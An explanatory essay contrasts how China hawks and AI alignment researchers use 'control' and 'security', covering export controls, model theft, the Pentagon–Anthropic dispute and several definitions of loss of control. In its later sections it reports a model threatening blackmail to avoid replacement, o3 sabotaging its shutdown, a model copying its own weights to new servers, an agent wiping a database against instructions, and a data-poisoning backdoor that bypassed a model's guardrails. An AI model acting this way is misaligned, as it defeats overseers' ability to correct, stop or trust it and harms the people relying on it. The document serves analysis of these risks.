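# What "control" and "security" mean to China hawks and to AI alignment researchers

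## What are the two meanings, and who uses each?

In American debates about artificial intelligence (AI), two groups warn of "losing control" of the technology and call for more "security", but they mean different things by these words. The first group, mostly people in politics and foreign policy, fears that China's government will get hold of the best AI, or of the chips and factories needed to build it. The second group, mostly computer scientists, fears that an AI system will escape all human control, whichever country built it.

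A China hawk is someone in politics or policy who sees China's government as the main threat to the United States and wants America to stay ahead of it and deny it technology. Examples include Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks of Indiana. *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reports both men's concern that China is eroding the American lead. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) covers a hearing earlier the same month at which lawmakers of both parties backed keeping that lead. In testimony to Congress, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, described an "illicit campaign to acquire American AI capabilities" and use them for the Chinese Communist Party's ends (Mahmood, 2026).

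Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems tend to use their abilities in line with human intentions, which is called alignment. They also study what happens when systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers or users did not intend. Alignment is difficult partly because a modern model's behaviour comes from training, not line-by-line programming, and developers cannot fully predict it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Experts disagree about the danger from misalignment in far more capable systems. Some find human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them.

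Both groups also worry about misuse, which is a separate danger. In misuse, the system works as intended, but a person uses it to cause harm, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Some officials call this "weaponization".

The term "alignment" also doesn't specify whose intentions an AI should follow. Bengio and colleagues say these could be the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. So a Chinese model that served the Communist Party would be well aligned with its makers, and a China hawk would fear it more for that reason. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, described something close to this when he told Congress that the main deliberate shaping Anthropic could find in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, was to make them conform to party doctrine (Clark 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*).

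Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. Export controls are legal limits on selling goods abroad. In AI they mainly cover advanced chips and the machines that make them, and Washington has tightened them against China in steps since October 2022. They can also cover finished models. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable and Mythos models on national-security grounds, and the suspension lasted more than two weeks, according to The News International's *US lifts export ban on Anthropic's powerful Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). Access began to return on 1 July, after the Commerce Department lifted restrictions that Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, calls export controls.

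AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches people at most mental work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. People in Washington use the terms more loosely. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, defined AGI as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and "can take action without human intervention", so his definition requires independence as well as ability. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now campaigns on the subject, has spoken of "artificial superintelligence or AGI itself" as if they were the same thing.

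### Where the groups meet

China hawks and alignment researchers meet most visibly in congressional committees. The House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party exists to examine competition with China, yet its witnesses in June 2025 included Clark and Beall.

Think tanks, donors and companies connected the groups earlier. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay by a critic of American chip policy, traces the idea of governing AI by restricting computing hardware back to alignment circles. Clark was among the researchers who explored it in a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. The concern at first was misuse by anyone, but by the essay's account it narrowed to China around 2021 and 2022. The essay attributes much of this change to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank with major funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that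 also pays for work on catastrophic AI risk. Former staff of the think tank then took jobs in the White House and the Commerce Department and drove the export controls.

The essay presents the turn towards China as a mistake. How far these people swayed the administration is a matter of judgement, but the overlap of staff and money is easier to check. If the history is even roughly right, alignment researchers helped to invent the hawks' favourite tool.

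A reader also can't tell the meaning from the speaker's institution. In a September 2026 foreign-policy paper, the Center for American Progress, a think tank with no special tie to computer science, used the researchers' meaning when it urged American and Chinese officials to discuss "the risk of humans losing control" of the most advanced models. On a Carnegie Endowment podcast about competition with China, the host Christopher Chivvis asked whether policymakers were overstating the threats from China "or by artificial intelligence itself", treating the two as separate.

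### One sentence, four questions

Take the sentence "America must not lose control of AI". A hawk and an alignment researcher could both sign it. Four questions separate them.

| | China hawk | Alignment researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds control now? | The United States, through its companies and its export laws | Whoever builds and runs each system, in any country |
| Control over what? | Chips, factories, weights, expertise, the power to set standards | What the system does, and whether people can correct or stop it |
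| How does it go? | Smuggling, theft, copying, or America slowing down | The system acts on goals nobody intended and gets round oversight |
| Who has it afterwards? | China's government | Possibly nobody |

For the hawk, control today means possessing AI systems and keeping a lead over China, measured in months. Mahmood's testimony cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. For the alignment researcher, a laboratory in either country controls its systems to the extent that its staff can direct them, regardless of who is ahead, and that extent is uncertain even inside the company. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers now use AI systems to automate major parts of their own safety and oversight work. Staff therefore rely on some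 AI systems to assess whether they control others.

The two groups differ just as much over what is to be controlled. For hawks, it is things that can cross a border. Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. Even owning every advanced chip in the world would not guarantee a country this ability, which a small firm with one rented server might have in full.

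China hawks usually describe losing control as having it taken by somebody. In *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), Beall told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party of an estimate that smugglers had moved about 100,000 advanced AI chips, worth some $2 billion, into China in a single year. Rivals can also copy models without smuggling anything. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic complained in July 2026 that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. America could also lose through its own caution, and Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist who testified alongside Beall, warned against slowing down until China overtakes it.

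The researcher fears a loss of control that could happen without a thief or a rival. Bengio and colleagues identify three conditions that must all hold: a system has the abilities to undermine control, it tends to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. All three could be met in a locked data centre in Virginia. Mahnken counts slowing down as a way to lose, but it would give the researcher more time for testing.

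China hawks can always name who gains control when someone loses it, because they see it passing from one government to another, much as territory does. In the alignment researchers' scenario, there may be no new holder. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that enough disruption can make people lose control without any AI gaining it. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they treat it as always relative to who has it and at what level, so one group can control a situation that another has lost control of. On that view, the sample sentence is incomplete because it doesn't specify whether "America" means a state in relation to other states or the people who live there in relation to their machines.

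Suppose Chinese spies copy the weights of an American model that does exactly what its users tell it. For the hawk, this is the disaster itself. The researcher sees a serious danger of misuse, but not a loss of control, because the model still obeys someone. Now suppose that a system in a perfectly guarded American laboratory hides its actions from the staff, copies itself to other machines and resists every attempt to shut it down. No rival has gained anything, but no one controls the system. People who agree with the sentence without saying which case they mean only appear to agree with each other, and would disagree if somebody spelled out what it meant.

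### Three kinds of "AI security"

"Security" has a similar problem, with three meanings in circulation.

One meaning of "security" is protecting AI from theft. A headline in Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* mentions a House bill directing the National Security Agency to write an "AI security playbook" amid the race with China. Bengio and colleagues use the word in a related technical sense, in which a secure system resists interference such as cyberattacks or leaks of its source code. In both uses, security means protecting the model from dangers outside it.

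"AI security" can also mean protecting the country from AI controlled by foreign adversaries. The No Adversarial AI Act, which Krishnamoorthi and the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, introduced in 2025, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models. The ban is based on the foreign government behind the software, so it would apply even if the software worked perfectly.

The third sense is protecting people from the AI itself. Bengio and colleagues call this "safety", meaning that a system is unlikely to cause harm through either misuse or malfunction. Governments have not kept to that division between safety and security, and Britain's AI Safety Institute is now called the AI Security Institute. The difference matters in practice because keeping every intruder away from a misaligned model secures it in the first sense but does nothing to protect people from the model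 itself.

### People in both groups

China hawks and alignment researchers have overlapping concerns about China and misalignment. Beall helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, co-founded Gladstone AI, a company focused on the security of advanced models, and now runs government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk to technologists in Washington, Beall (2025) called for tighter export controls and an end to Chinese researchers' access to restricted chips through American cloud services. Beall also called for alignment research on the scale of the Manhattan Project, shutdown mechanisms that a superhuman system could not override, and a "grand bargain" with China.

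Those demands fit together because Beall describes two races. One is with China for economic and military supremacy, and the other is humanity's race against time as superintelligence approaches. "Conflating these races invites catastrophe," he told the audience.

Clark's testimony also covers both meanings. Clark asked Congress to strengthen chip controls and restrict the export of certain model weights, and also asked for federal capacity to test models for national-security and other risks. In one Anthropic experiment, the company's model Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional firm, where emails implied that an executive would soon replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair. Clark called the set-up extreme and said Anthropic had not seen this behaviour in the real world.

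Anthropic's commercial interest in limits on its Chinese competitors is a reason to treat the first half of this programme with caution. The second half would subject Anthropic's own models to examination. Clark linked the two halves in a remark about the blackmail result, saying of such risks that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". A hawk can take that as an argument for winning the race, while an alignment researcher would first want evidence that anyone can manage such risks at home.

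## What does "losing control of AI" mean to China hawks?

In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that the "biggest risk" of AI was China getting ahead (Quaggin, 2026, *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*). Hawks broadly share that view, but they use "control" to mean at least five things. They may want to keep chips, model weights and know-how out of China, to secure the supply chain and data centres that AI depends on, or to decide whose technology other countries adopt. Some mean a dictatorship's power over its own people, and the military has long used the word for command over weapons. Speakers seldom say which they mean. A policy that strengthens American control in one sense can weaken it in another, and people who all want America to win have disagreed about such policies.

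### Keeping the technology from China

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, has made one of the broadest claims. Its testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 January 2026, *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, says AI will determine whether America and its allies or a group of totalitarian regimes "control the means to lead in virtually all technologies". It compares selling China advanced chips to selling it the propulsion systems that keep American submarines quiet.

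This supports export controls on chips. Leading in AI takes engineers, data, electricity and computing power. The FDD witness conceded that China has plenty of the first three but said it can't make advanced chips in quantity. David Feith (2026), a fellow of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, called computing power "China's principal chokepoint in the AI race" in *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June. He said Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times more powerful than the best from the Chinese company Huawei. He also cited an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a policy group, that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. A lead like this tends to grow, because developers with more chips can run more experiments and train larger models.

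Some of the best evidence for the hawks' view comes from China. The FDD witness quoted Lin Junyang, a leading AI scientist at Alibaba, who gave a Chinese company at most a 20% chance of leading the world within five years. He attributed the low odds to a shortage of computing power. Lin is in a position to know, though a scientist who wants more chips also has a reason to stress the shortage.

The goal predates ChatGPT. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel set up by Congress, recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. Critics reply that export controls push China to build its own chips. Feith answered that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable American controls, so Beijing would have pursued chips anyway. That is a good answer to the claim that controls created China's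 drive for self-reliance, but they may still have sped it up.

Smuggling is a bigger problem for the policy. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle figure, roughly 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Feith reads the smuggling as a sign that the controls are hurting China, which is reasonable. It also means that Washington had already lost control, in the hawks' own sense, of many of the chips it was trying to keep out of China.

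Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing any. As of June, they were renting time on chips in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Virginia. Feith urged Congress to close this gap with the Remote Access Security Act, one of a set of bills. Others would limit sales of the most capable chips, press Japan and the Netherlands to stop selling China the machines that make them, and require chipmakers to add features for detecting smuggling.

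To China hawks, losing control of AI includes the theft of model weights and trade secrets, as well as the loss of chips. In *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Yusuf Mahmood (2026) told the House China committee on 16 April that a rival could use stolen model weights "immediately" but would have to work to apply stolen trade secrets. Mahmood's clearest case of theft involved trade secrets. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing more than two thousand pages about the company's AI.

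Distillation is harder to police because it starts with ordinary questions to a model. Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Mahmood argues that China's steady lag of about seven months is evidence of copying, since independent work would be unlikely to trail so evenly. This inference is weak because companies that read the same published research but have fewer chips might also trail by a steady margin. Mahmood also admits that it is hard to estimate how much distillation helps Chinese companies.

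Know-how is the hardest of these to keep, because it moves with people. Mahmood notes that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions earned their undergraduate degrees in China, and that Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with state intelligence. But with a share that large, America also owes much of its lead to these researchers, and shutting them out would send know-how to China faster than most spies could.

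Mahmood suggested that Congress let the Pentagon set minimum security standards for every large American AI developer, including those that don't sell to the Pentagon. Wanting to keep AI from China can therefore lead to new rules for American companies, though these rules would be about theft and sabotage.

### Securing the supply chain and data centres

Hawks also worry about Chinese products coming into America. Feith warned against building "the foundation of our AI future on insecure foreign-adversary technology", and listed power inverters, transformers, optical transceivers and servers among the equipment that data centres often get from China. Someone could compromise these parts or manipulate them remotely, so even if a company protected all its chips and weights from theft, somebody abroad might still be able to cut its power.

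Feith wanted Congress to direct the Commerce Department to protect new data centres using its powers over foreign communications technology. The Chip EQUIP Act, another of the bills, would help keep machines from hostile countries out of American chip factories that receive public money.

Mahmood extended the worry to training data. In 2025 a lone Western researcher, at almost no cost, planted text in public code that DeepSeek later used to train its R1 model. The text gave R1 a backdoor, a hidden trigger that let the researcher get past its safety guardrails. Other researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters, and that the number needed did not grow with model size. Mahmood warned that Chinese intelligence could do worse to an American model and turn it into a "sleeper agent".

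Here the hawks come closest to the alignment researchers, because both fear a model that secretly works against its owners. Mahmood draws on *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, which found that training against a backdoor can teach a model to hide it. The same tests could help both groups, but the hawks look for an intruder who poisoned the model to serve someone else, while the researchers think a model might turn against its owners without any intruder.

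Researchers have demonstrated backdoors that respond to a specific trigger, but a model that quietly advances Chinese interests wherever people use it is still hypothetical. Mahmood's prediction that Chinese operatives would succeed unless someone stopped them goes well beyond the evidence from experiments on a 13-billion-parameter model.

### Deciding whose technology the world uses

At the hearing on 11 June, Senator Banks said that the nation leading in AI "will set the terms of the world's economy", according to Quaggin. Feith told the same hearing that "America should want the U.S. AI stack to dominate global markets". The stack includes chips, cloud services, models and applications. If other countries build on American technology, American companies and officials, rather than Chinese ones, get a say in the rules. The policy is therefore to export more of this technology, at least to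 friendly countries.

Control in one sense can undermine control in another. If control means that others depend on American products, selling chips to China might look like a way to get it. The FDD witness described a common argument in Washington that China would become "addicted" to American chips and give up making its own. The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them in July, and approved the more powerful H200 in December.

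Feith and the FDD witness both opposed these sales. They argued that Chinese officials treat imports as a stopgap until domestic chips catch up, and that Chinese companies with better chips would sell rival AI systems to other countries. Later events give the argument some support, since China had received no H200s as of April 2026, which Feith thought might reflect resistance in Beijing as much as American restrictions. But he also suggested that some Chinese buyers were holding out for better chips or already getting them by other routes, so the delay doesn't prove that China would refuse to depend on Nvidia.

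The fear of addiction now also extends to American companies that use Chinese AI. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) announced a joint report that the chairmen of two House committees released on 20 November 2026. Their investigation concerned American companies that build products on Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The chairmen asked whether American policy was leaving companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. A company that downloads such a model controls it in the sense that it possesses a copy and can run it on its own machines, but the company may still depend on China for the next version.

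### A government's power over its people

Hawks also use "control" to describe what the Chinese Communist Party does to Chinese citizens. Feith told the Senate committee that AI offers "personalized state power". A government can combine location data, purchases, biometric scans and medical records to track and coerce individuals on a scale that earlier dictators could not. Feith asked whether AI would serve governments restrained by elections and courts, or governments like Beijing's, which might then export the system.

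This gives the race a moral purpose. Banks called it "a moral race for our country" later that month. This view supports the same chip controls and explains why many hawks don't accept that an American lead and a Chinese lead are equally dangerous. If the winner's political system spreads with the technology, it matters a great deal who wins.

The AI in this scenario works properly and does what the police ask, but the citizens have lost control. Feith's test is whether anything restrains the government, so it could apply to a democracy as well.

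### Command over weapons

The Pentagon wrote about losing control of machines long before AGI became a topic in Congress. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input. It requires designs that guard against failures that could cause unintended attacks or "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties".

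That phrase describes an enemy taking over an American drone, which is close to the hawks' usual picture. But the directive also refers to "loss of control of the system" without mentioning unauthorised parties. Its definition of failure covers software errors and malfunctions as well as hacking and jamming, and testers must look for unexpected behaviour that emerges in complex surroundings. So the military's use of the term already covered machines that go wrong without enemy interference.

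The wording lasted about a decade. The Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2021), still used it in a set of proposed principles for autonomous weapons. In January 2023 the Pentagon replaced the directive with *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which refers instead to "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". The new directive still addresses the older concern in its rules on failure and in a requirement that people be able to "disengage or deactivate" systems that show unintended behaviour.

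Neither version bans autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 update, notes that Pentagon policy never required a "human in the loop". Designers must allow commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The 2023 text adds that minimising failure does not mean never attacking. A commander will accept some risk of error from a weapon that can stop a mass missile attack faster than a person could.

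An alignment researcher would recognise much of this, but the directive deals with the narrower problem of how an operator controls a particular weapon on a particular mission. The operator has control if the weapon does what the operator intends within a set time and area, and otherwise breaks off the attack or asks for instructions. Alignment researchers worry about general-purpose systems that might resist correction. The Pentagon's rules depend on a working off switch and on tests that show how the weapon will behave in battle, so they would fail with a system that could recognise a test or get round its off switch. The rules also exempt cyber systems and anything that isn't a weapon, so they wouldn't cover an AI agent loose on a company's servers.

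### Who decides how the military uses a model?

Command over weapons also depends on suppliers, and in 2026 the Pentagon publicly clashed with one of them, Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

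The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave them three days to agree and said that otherwise the department would either label the company a supply-chain risk or use emergency powers to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products and said that Americans would decide their country's fate, "NOT some out-of-control, Radical Left AI company". About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from doing business with Anthropic.

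Trump used "out of control" to describe a company that wouldn't take orders. Hegseth had raised no complaint about the model's safety at the meeting and had praised its "exquisite capabilities".

The government has a serious argument. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and armed forces that rely on a supplier need to know that it won't withdraw its product during a war. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), where Mahmood works, filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington appeals court. Its lawyer, Joel Thayer, objected to a company "reserving a private veto over lawful operations" after becoming part of military systems. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. No commander would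 want a mission to wait for that call, whatever the supplier's principles, and the next supplier's principles might be worse.

Anthropic denied wanting a role in military operations. In March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that operational decisions belonged to the military and that the company's two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. Anthropic objected to lethal autonomous warfare because it thought Claude could not carry it out reliably, and to mass surveillance mainly because of what a capable model would let a government do. Amodei had written in January about the danger of AI abuses "within democracies", which is the same fear of personalised state power that Feith has about Beijing, applied to Washington.

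Michael's justification for the designation also sounded like a worry about the model itself. A memo of 2 March warned that Claude might "drift" and that the Pentagon would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the military had it, and that the model could not change by itself. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of Anthropic as the reason for the designation. Anthropic had cited the unreliability of AI to argue against using Claude for autonomous killing. The Pentagon had cited it to argue against depending on Anthropic, though switching suppliers would not solve that problem.

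On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. The court noted that the law Hegseth had used was about sabotage by an "adversary". It also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, after the formal designation, that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

A federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on 25 September, upholding a parallel designation under another law by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". Although the case is about who gives Claude orders, Katsas had also worried at the hearing in May about the model itself, saying that "the model is still unpredictable", according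 to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree.

Wanting to beat China did not determine which side people took. The Institute for Progress, whose chip estimates Feith used to argue for export controls, was among the groups that filed a brief for Anthropic, according to the court records in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers also filed one.

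## What does "loss of control" mean to alignment researchers?

Alignment researchers usually say that people have lost control of an AI system when it acts outside human direction and nobody can correct or stop it. They disagree about how much harm the system must do, how long it must be out of control, and whether it must resist people at all. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on spotting such events from public information, quotes a policy practitioner who called the term "poorly defined to date". Taken literally, the term covers a chatbot that gets around one of its own guardrails, but some researchers reserve it for disasters on the scale of a war or worse. Two people who agree about the facts can therefore disagree about whether loss of control is already happening or still hypothetical.

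"AI control" is also the name of a research programme on using AI systems that may not be trustworthy.

### Outside anyone's control

The 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) speaks of loss of control when nobody controls a general-purpose AI system, or several of them, and getting control back would be "either extremely costly or impossible". This definition excludes the hawks' case of a stolen model that obeys the thief, because the thief controls it.

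The condition about cost is hard to meet. Bengio and colleagues treat these scenarios as hypothetical and distinguish them from the ordinary misbehaviour of today's systems. In one laboratory study, researchers told a model that certain files were its own code and weights, and it copied them to new servers when it had the chance. The report treats this as a limited demonstration of an ability a system would need to escape.

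The 2025 edition of the report used a slightly different test, "no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still uses that phrase. The change matters if people know how to stop a system, but only by doing something extremely harmful, such as switching off a country's electricity. That case fits the 2026 edition's wording better, because people would still have a clear path to regaining control.

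*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases an emergency plan on the newer wording. Governments need plans to contain a system by cutting off its data centres, networks or power when regaining control would be extremely costly. If regaining control would be impossible, no response plan can help, and the only useful measures are those taken beforehand, such as fitting power plants with physical shutdown controls that only people can operate. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the field has no agreed definition of loss of control and that other emergency plans use broader ones.

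*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) has one of the broadest definitions. Under it, developers have lost control once they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. That would include a system that was merely erratic, although the paper only assesses the evidence about systems that seek power.

### Apollo's three degrees

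*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) is a thorough attempt to sort out these definitions. It was published by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Stix and colleagues wanted a definition that officials could act on, because legislators in America and Europe had begun to use "loss of control" in bills and codes.

Stix and colleagues compared two definitions that had each come out of long consultations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 Safety Report's definition also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. The difference matters for classifying events that have already happened. A coding assistant had recently wiped a company's live database after being told to change nothing. Its users had failed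 to direct it reliably, so a literal reader of the European code could call this loss of control, but they regained control easily, which puts the incident well outside the Safety Report's definition. Stix and colleagues feared that such confusion would lead people to raise false alarms over small failures and miss early signs of large ones.

Stix and colleagues looked at how other fields use "loss of control" and concluded that none had dealt with a system that might itself bring about the loss. In motoring, the phrase can mean a car swerving off its intended path, and in aviation, a plane leaving its flight path. American defence documents use it for an enemy taking over a weapon and also for stolen information, which is close to what China hawks mean.

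The team turned from definitions to scenarios. It searched 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies for passages that explained in some detail how an AI system could cause a particular outcome. Forty of these scenarios met at least one of four existing definitions of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough for the team to estimate the economic damage. The team plotted these 12 by severity, meaning how many people the event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. It used the graph to derive three degrees of loss of control.

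A **deviation** causes some harm but is easy to contain, and the playbook doesn't count it as loss of control. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion in damage. Stix and colleagues based this on a 2011 Department of Homeland Security assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted the sum for inflation. Examples of deviations include the wiped database and an incident in which OpenAI's agent Operator bought something for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option.

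**Bounded loss of control** starts at that threshold and stops short of existential catastrophe, the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. People can contain the event, but with difficulty and perhaps with heavy losses. Eight of the 12 scenarios fit this category. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and work at hospitals and ports slows drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, but recovery takes a long time.

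**Strict loss of control** is total and permanent, and its main example is human extinction. The other four scenarios fall into this category. The team found no accepted price for an existential catastrophe, so the $550 trillion at the top of their graph is only illustrative.

The degrees are useful because they let people say how bad an event they mean. The boundaries are less solid, as Stix and colleagues partly admit when they call them inexact. They used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so their graph can't show an event that costs little but is nearly impossible to stop. Because none of their concrete scenarios was small, they also inferred that small incidents don't count. But they had chosen works on the implications of future AI progress, which seldom discuss incidents as small as a deleted database.

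### What people can restrict today

The playbook's practical advice doesn't depend on where the boundaries lie. Researchers haven't agreed on which abilities or tendencies would let a system cause a serious loss of control, or how strong these would have to be, so Stix and colleagues focus on three things outside the model that people can already decide.

The deployment context is the system's job and the setting it works in. A model that drafts letters needs less scrutiny than the same model in a power grid, a military command or an AI laboratory, where one failure could set off others. Affordances are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, such as an internet connection or a payment account. Permissions are what it is allowed to do with them. An agent might have access to a company's servers but need a person's approval before changing anything on them. The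 advice is to give a system only the affordances and permissions its task requires, and to expect that more capable systems may persuade poorly informed users to grant more.

Stix and colleagues doubt that this restraint will last, because companies and governments gain money and strategic advantage by giving AI more important work with less supervision. They expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some system has enough ability and access that a single trigger could cause a bounded or strict loss of control. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. They think it highly unlikely that society would then avoid a loss-of-control threat forever, since no complex technology has ever been free of unknown faults. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but they give no probability or date, and the threat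 could take a very long time to arise.

### Safety limits, goals and warning signs

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) starts from industrial accidents. STAMP, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, treats accidents as failures of control, and STPA is its method of hazard analysis. An analyst draws the system as a loop in which a controller, such as a company's staff, sends commands to a process that includes the AI, and sensors report back on the process. The controller has lost control if the process leaves certain limits, called safety constraints, whatever the AI was trying to do and however small the damage.

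The analyst then looks for commands that could go wrong. For example, staff might fail to order an AI system to shut down, give the order when there was no need, give it too late, or lift it too soon. Timing is a particular worry with AI because it can act much faster than the people watching it. An accident can also happen when every part of the loop works as designed, because the parts interact badly or nobody set the right limits.

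Barrett and colleagues chose this method partly because they had found many rival ideas of loss of control. Some researchers regard it as a psychological harm in itself. Others see it as a hazard that may lead to harm. One writer describes a "control inversion" in which the AI comes to control the people who were supposed to control it. Writers also differ over whether the loss is quick or slow, and whether anyone intends it. The loop gives Barrett and colleagues a common way to describe how each kind of loss comes about. They worked through only a simple version, with human controllers, and leave open whether it would apply to AGI or superintelligence.

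Chin and colleagues define control by people's ability to set and achieve goals, which can't be foregone conclusions, so nobody controls the sunrise. They list four requirements for being in control. People must be able to set and change goals, they need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, they need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and the parts of their organisation must work toward roughly the same goals. A court swamped with fake evidence made by AI could lack the capacity to deal with it and lose control of its own work, even though no AI had gained control of the court.

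On this definition, people might keep control of what they care about, such as a reliable food supply, without directly controlling every AI system. They can also lose it to ordinary software, and Chin and colleagues say the potential for such losses has existed for a long time. A definition this broad helps in working out why an institution is failing, but it is less useful as a warning about AI, because many institutions failed to achieve their goals before AI was available.

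The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, has proposed a warning system for loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. It lists seven warning signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. The warning scale has a baseline and five levels.

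| Level | What observers would see |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No warning signs, even in tests |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Several studies pointing to the same sign, or isolated incidents in real use |
| 3, high | Consistent incidents across different uses, or two or more signs in one system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, concealment, measurable harm |
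| 5, emergency | Safeguards fail, corrections don't work, and harm occurs on a large scale |

The lower levels depend on how common the warning signs are, while the top two also depend on damage. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to say which level the world has reached. Some of their evidence comes from laboratory tests. In one, by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. But they write that the seven signs have also appeared in real deployments, which would mean at least level 2 according to their table.

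### One escaped agent

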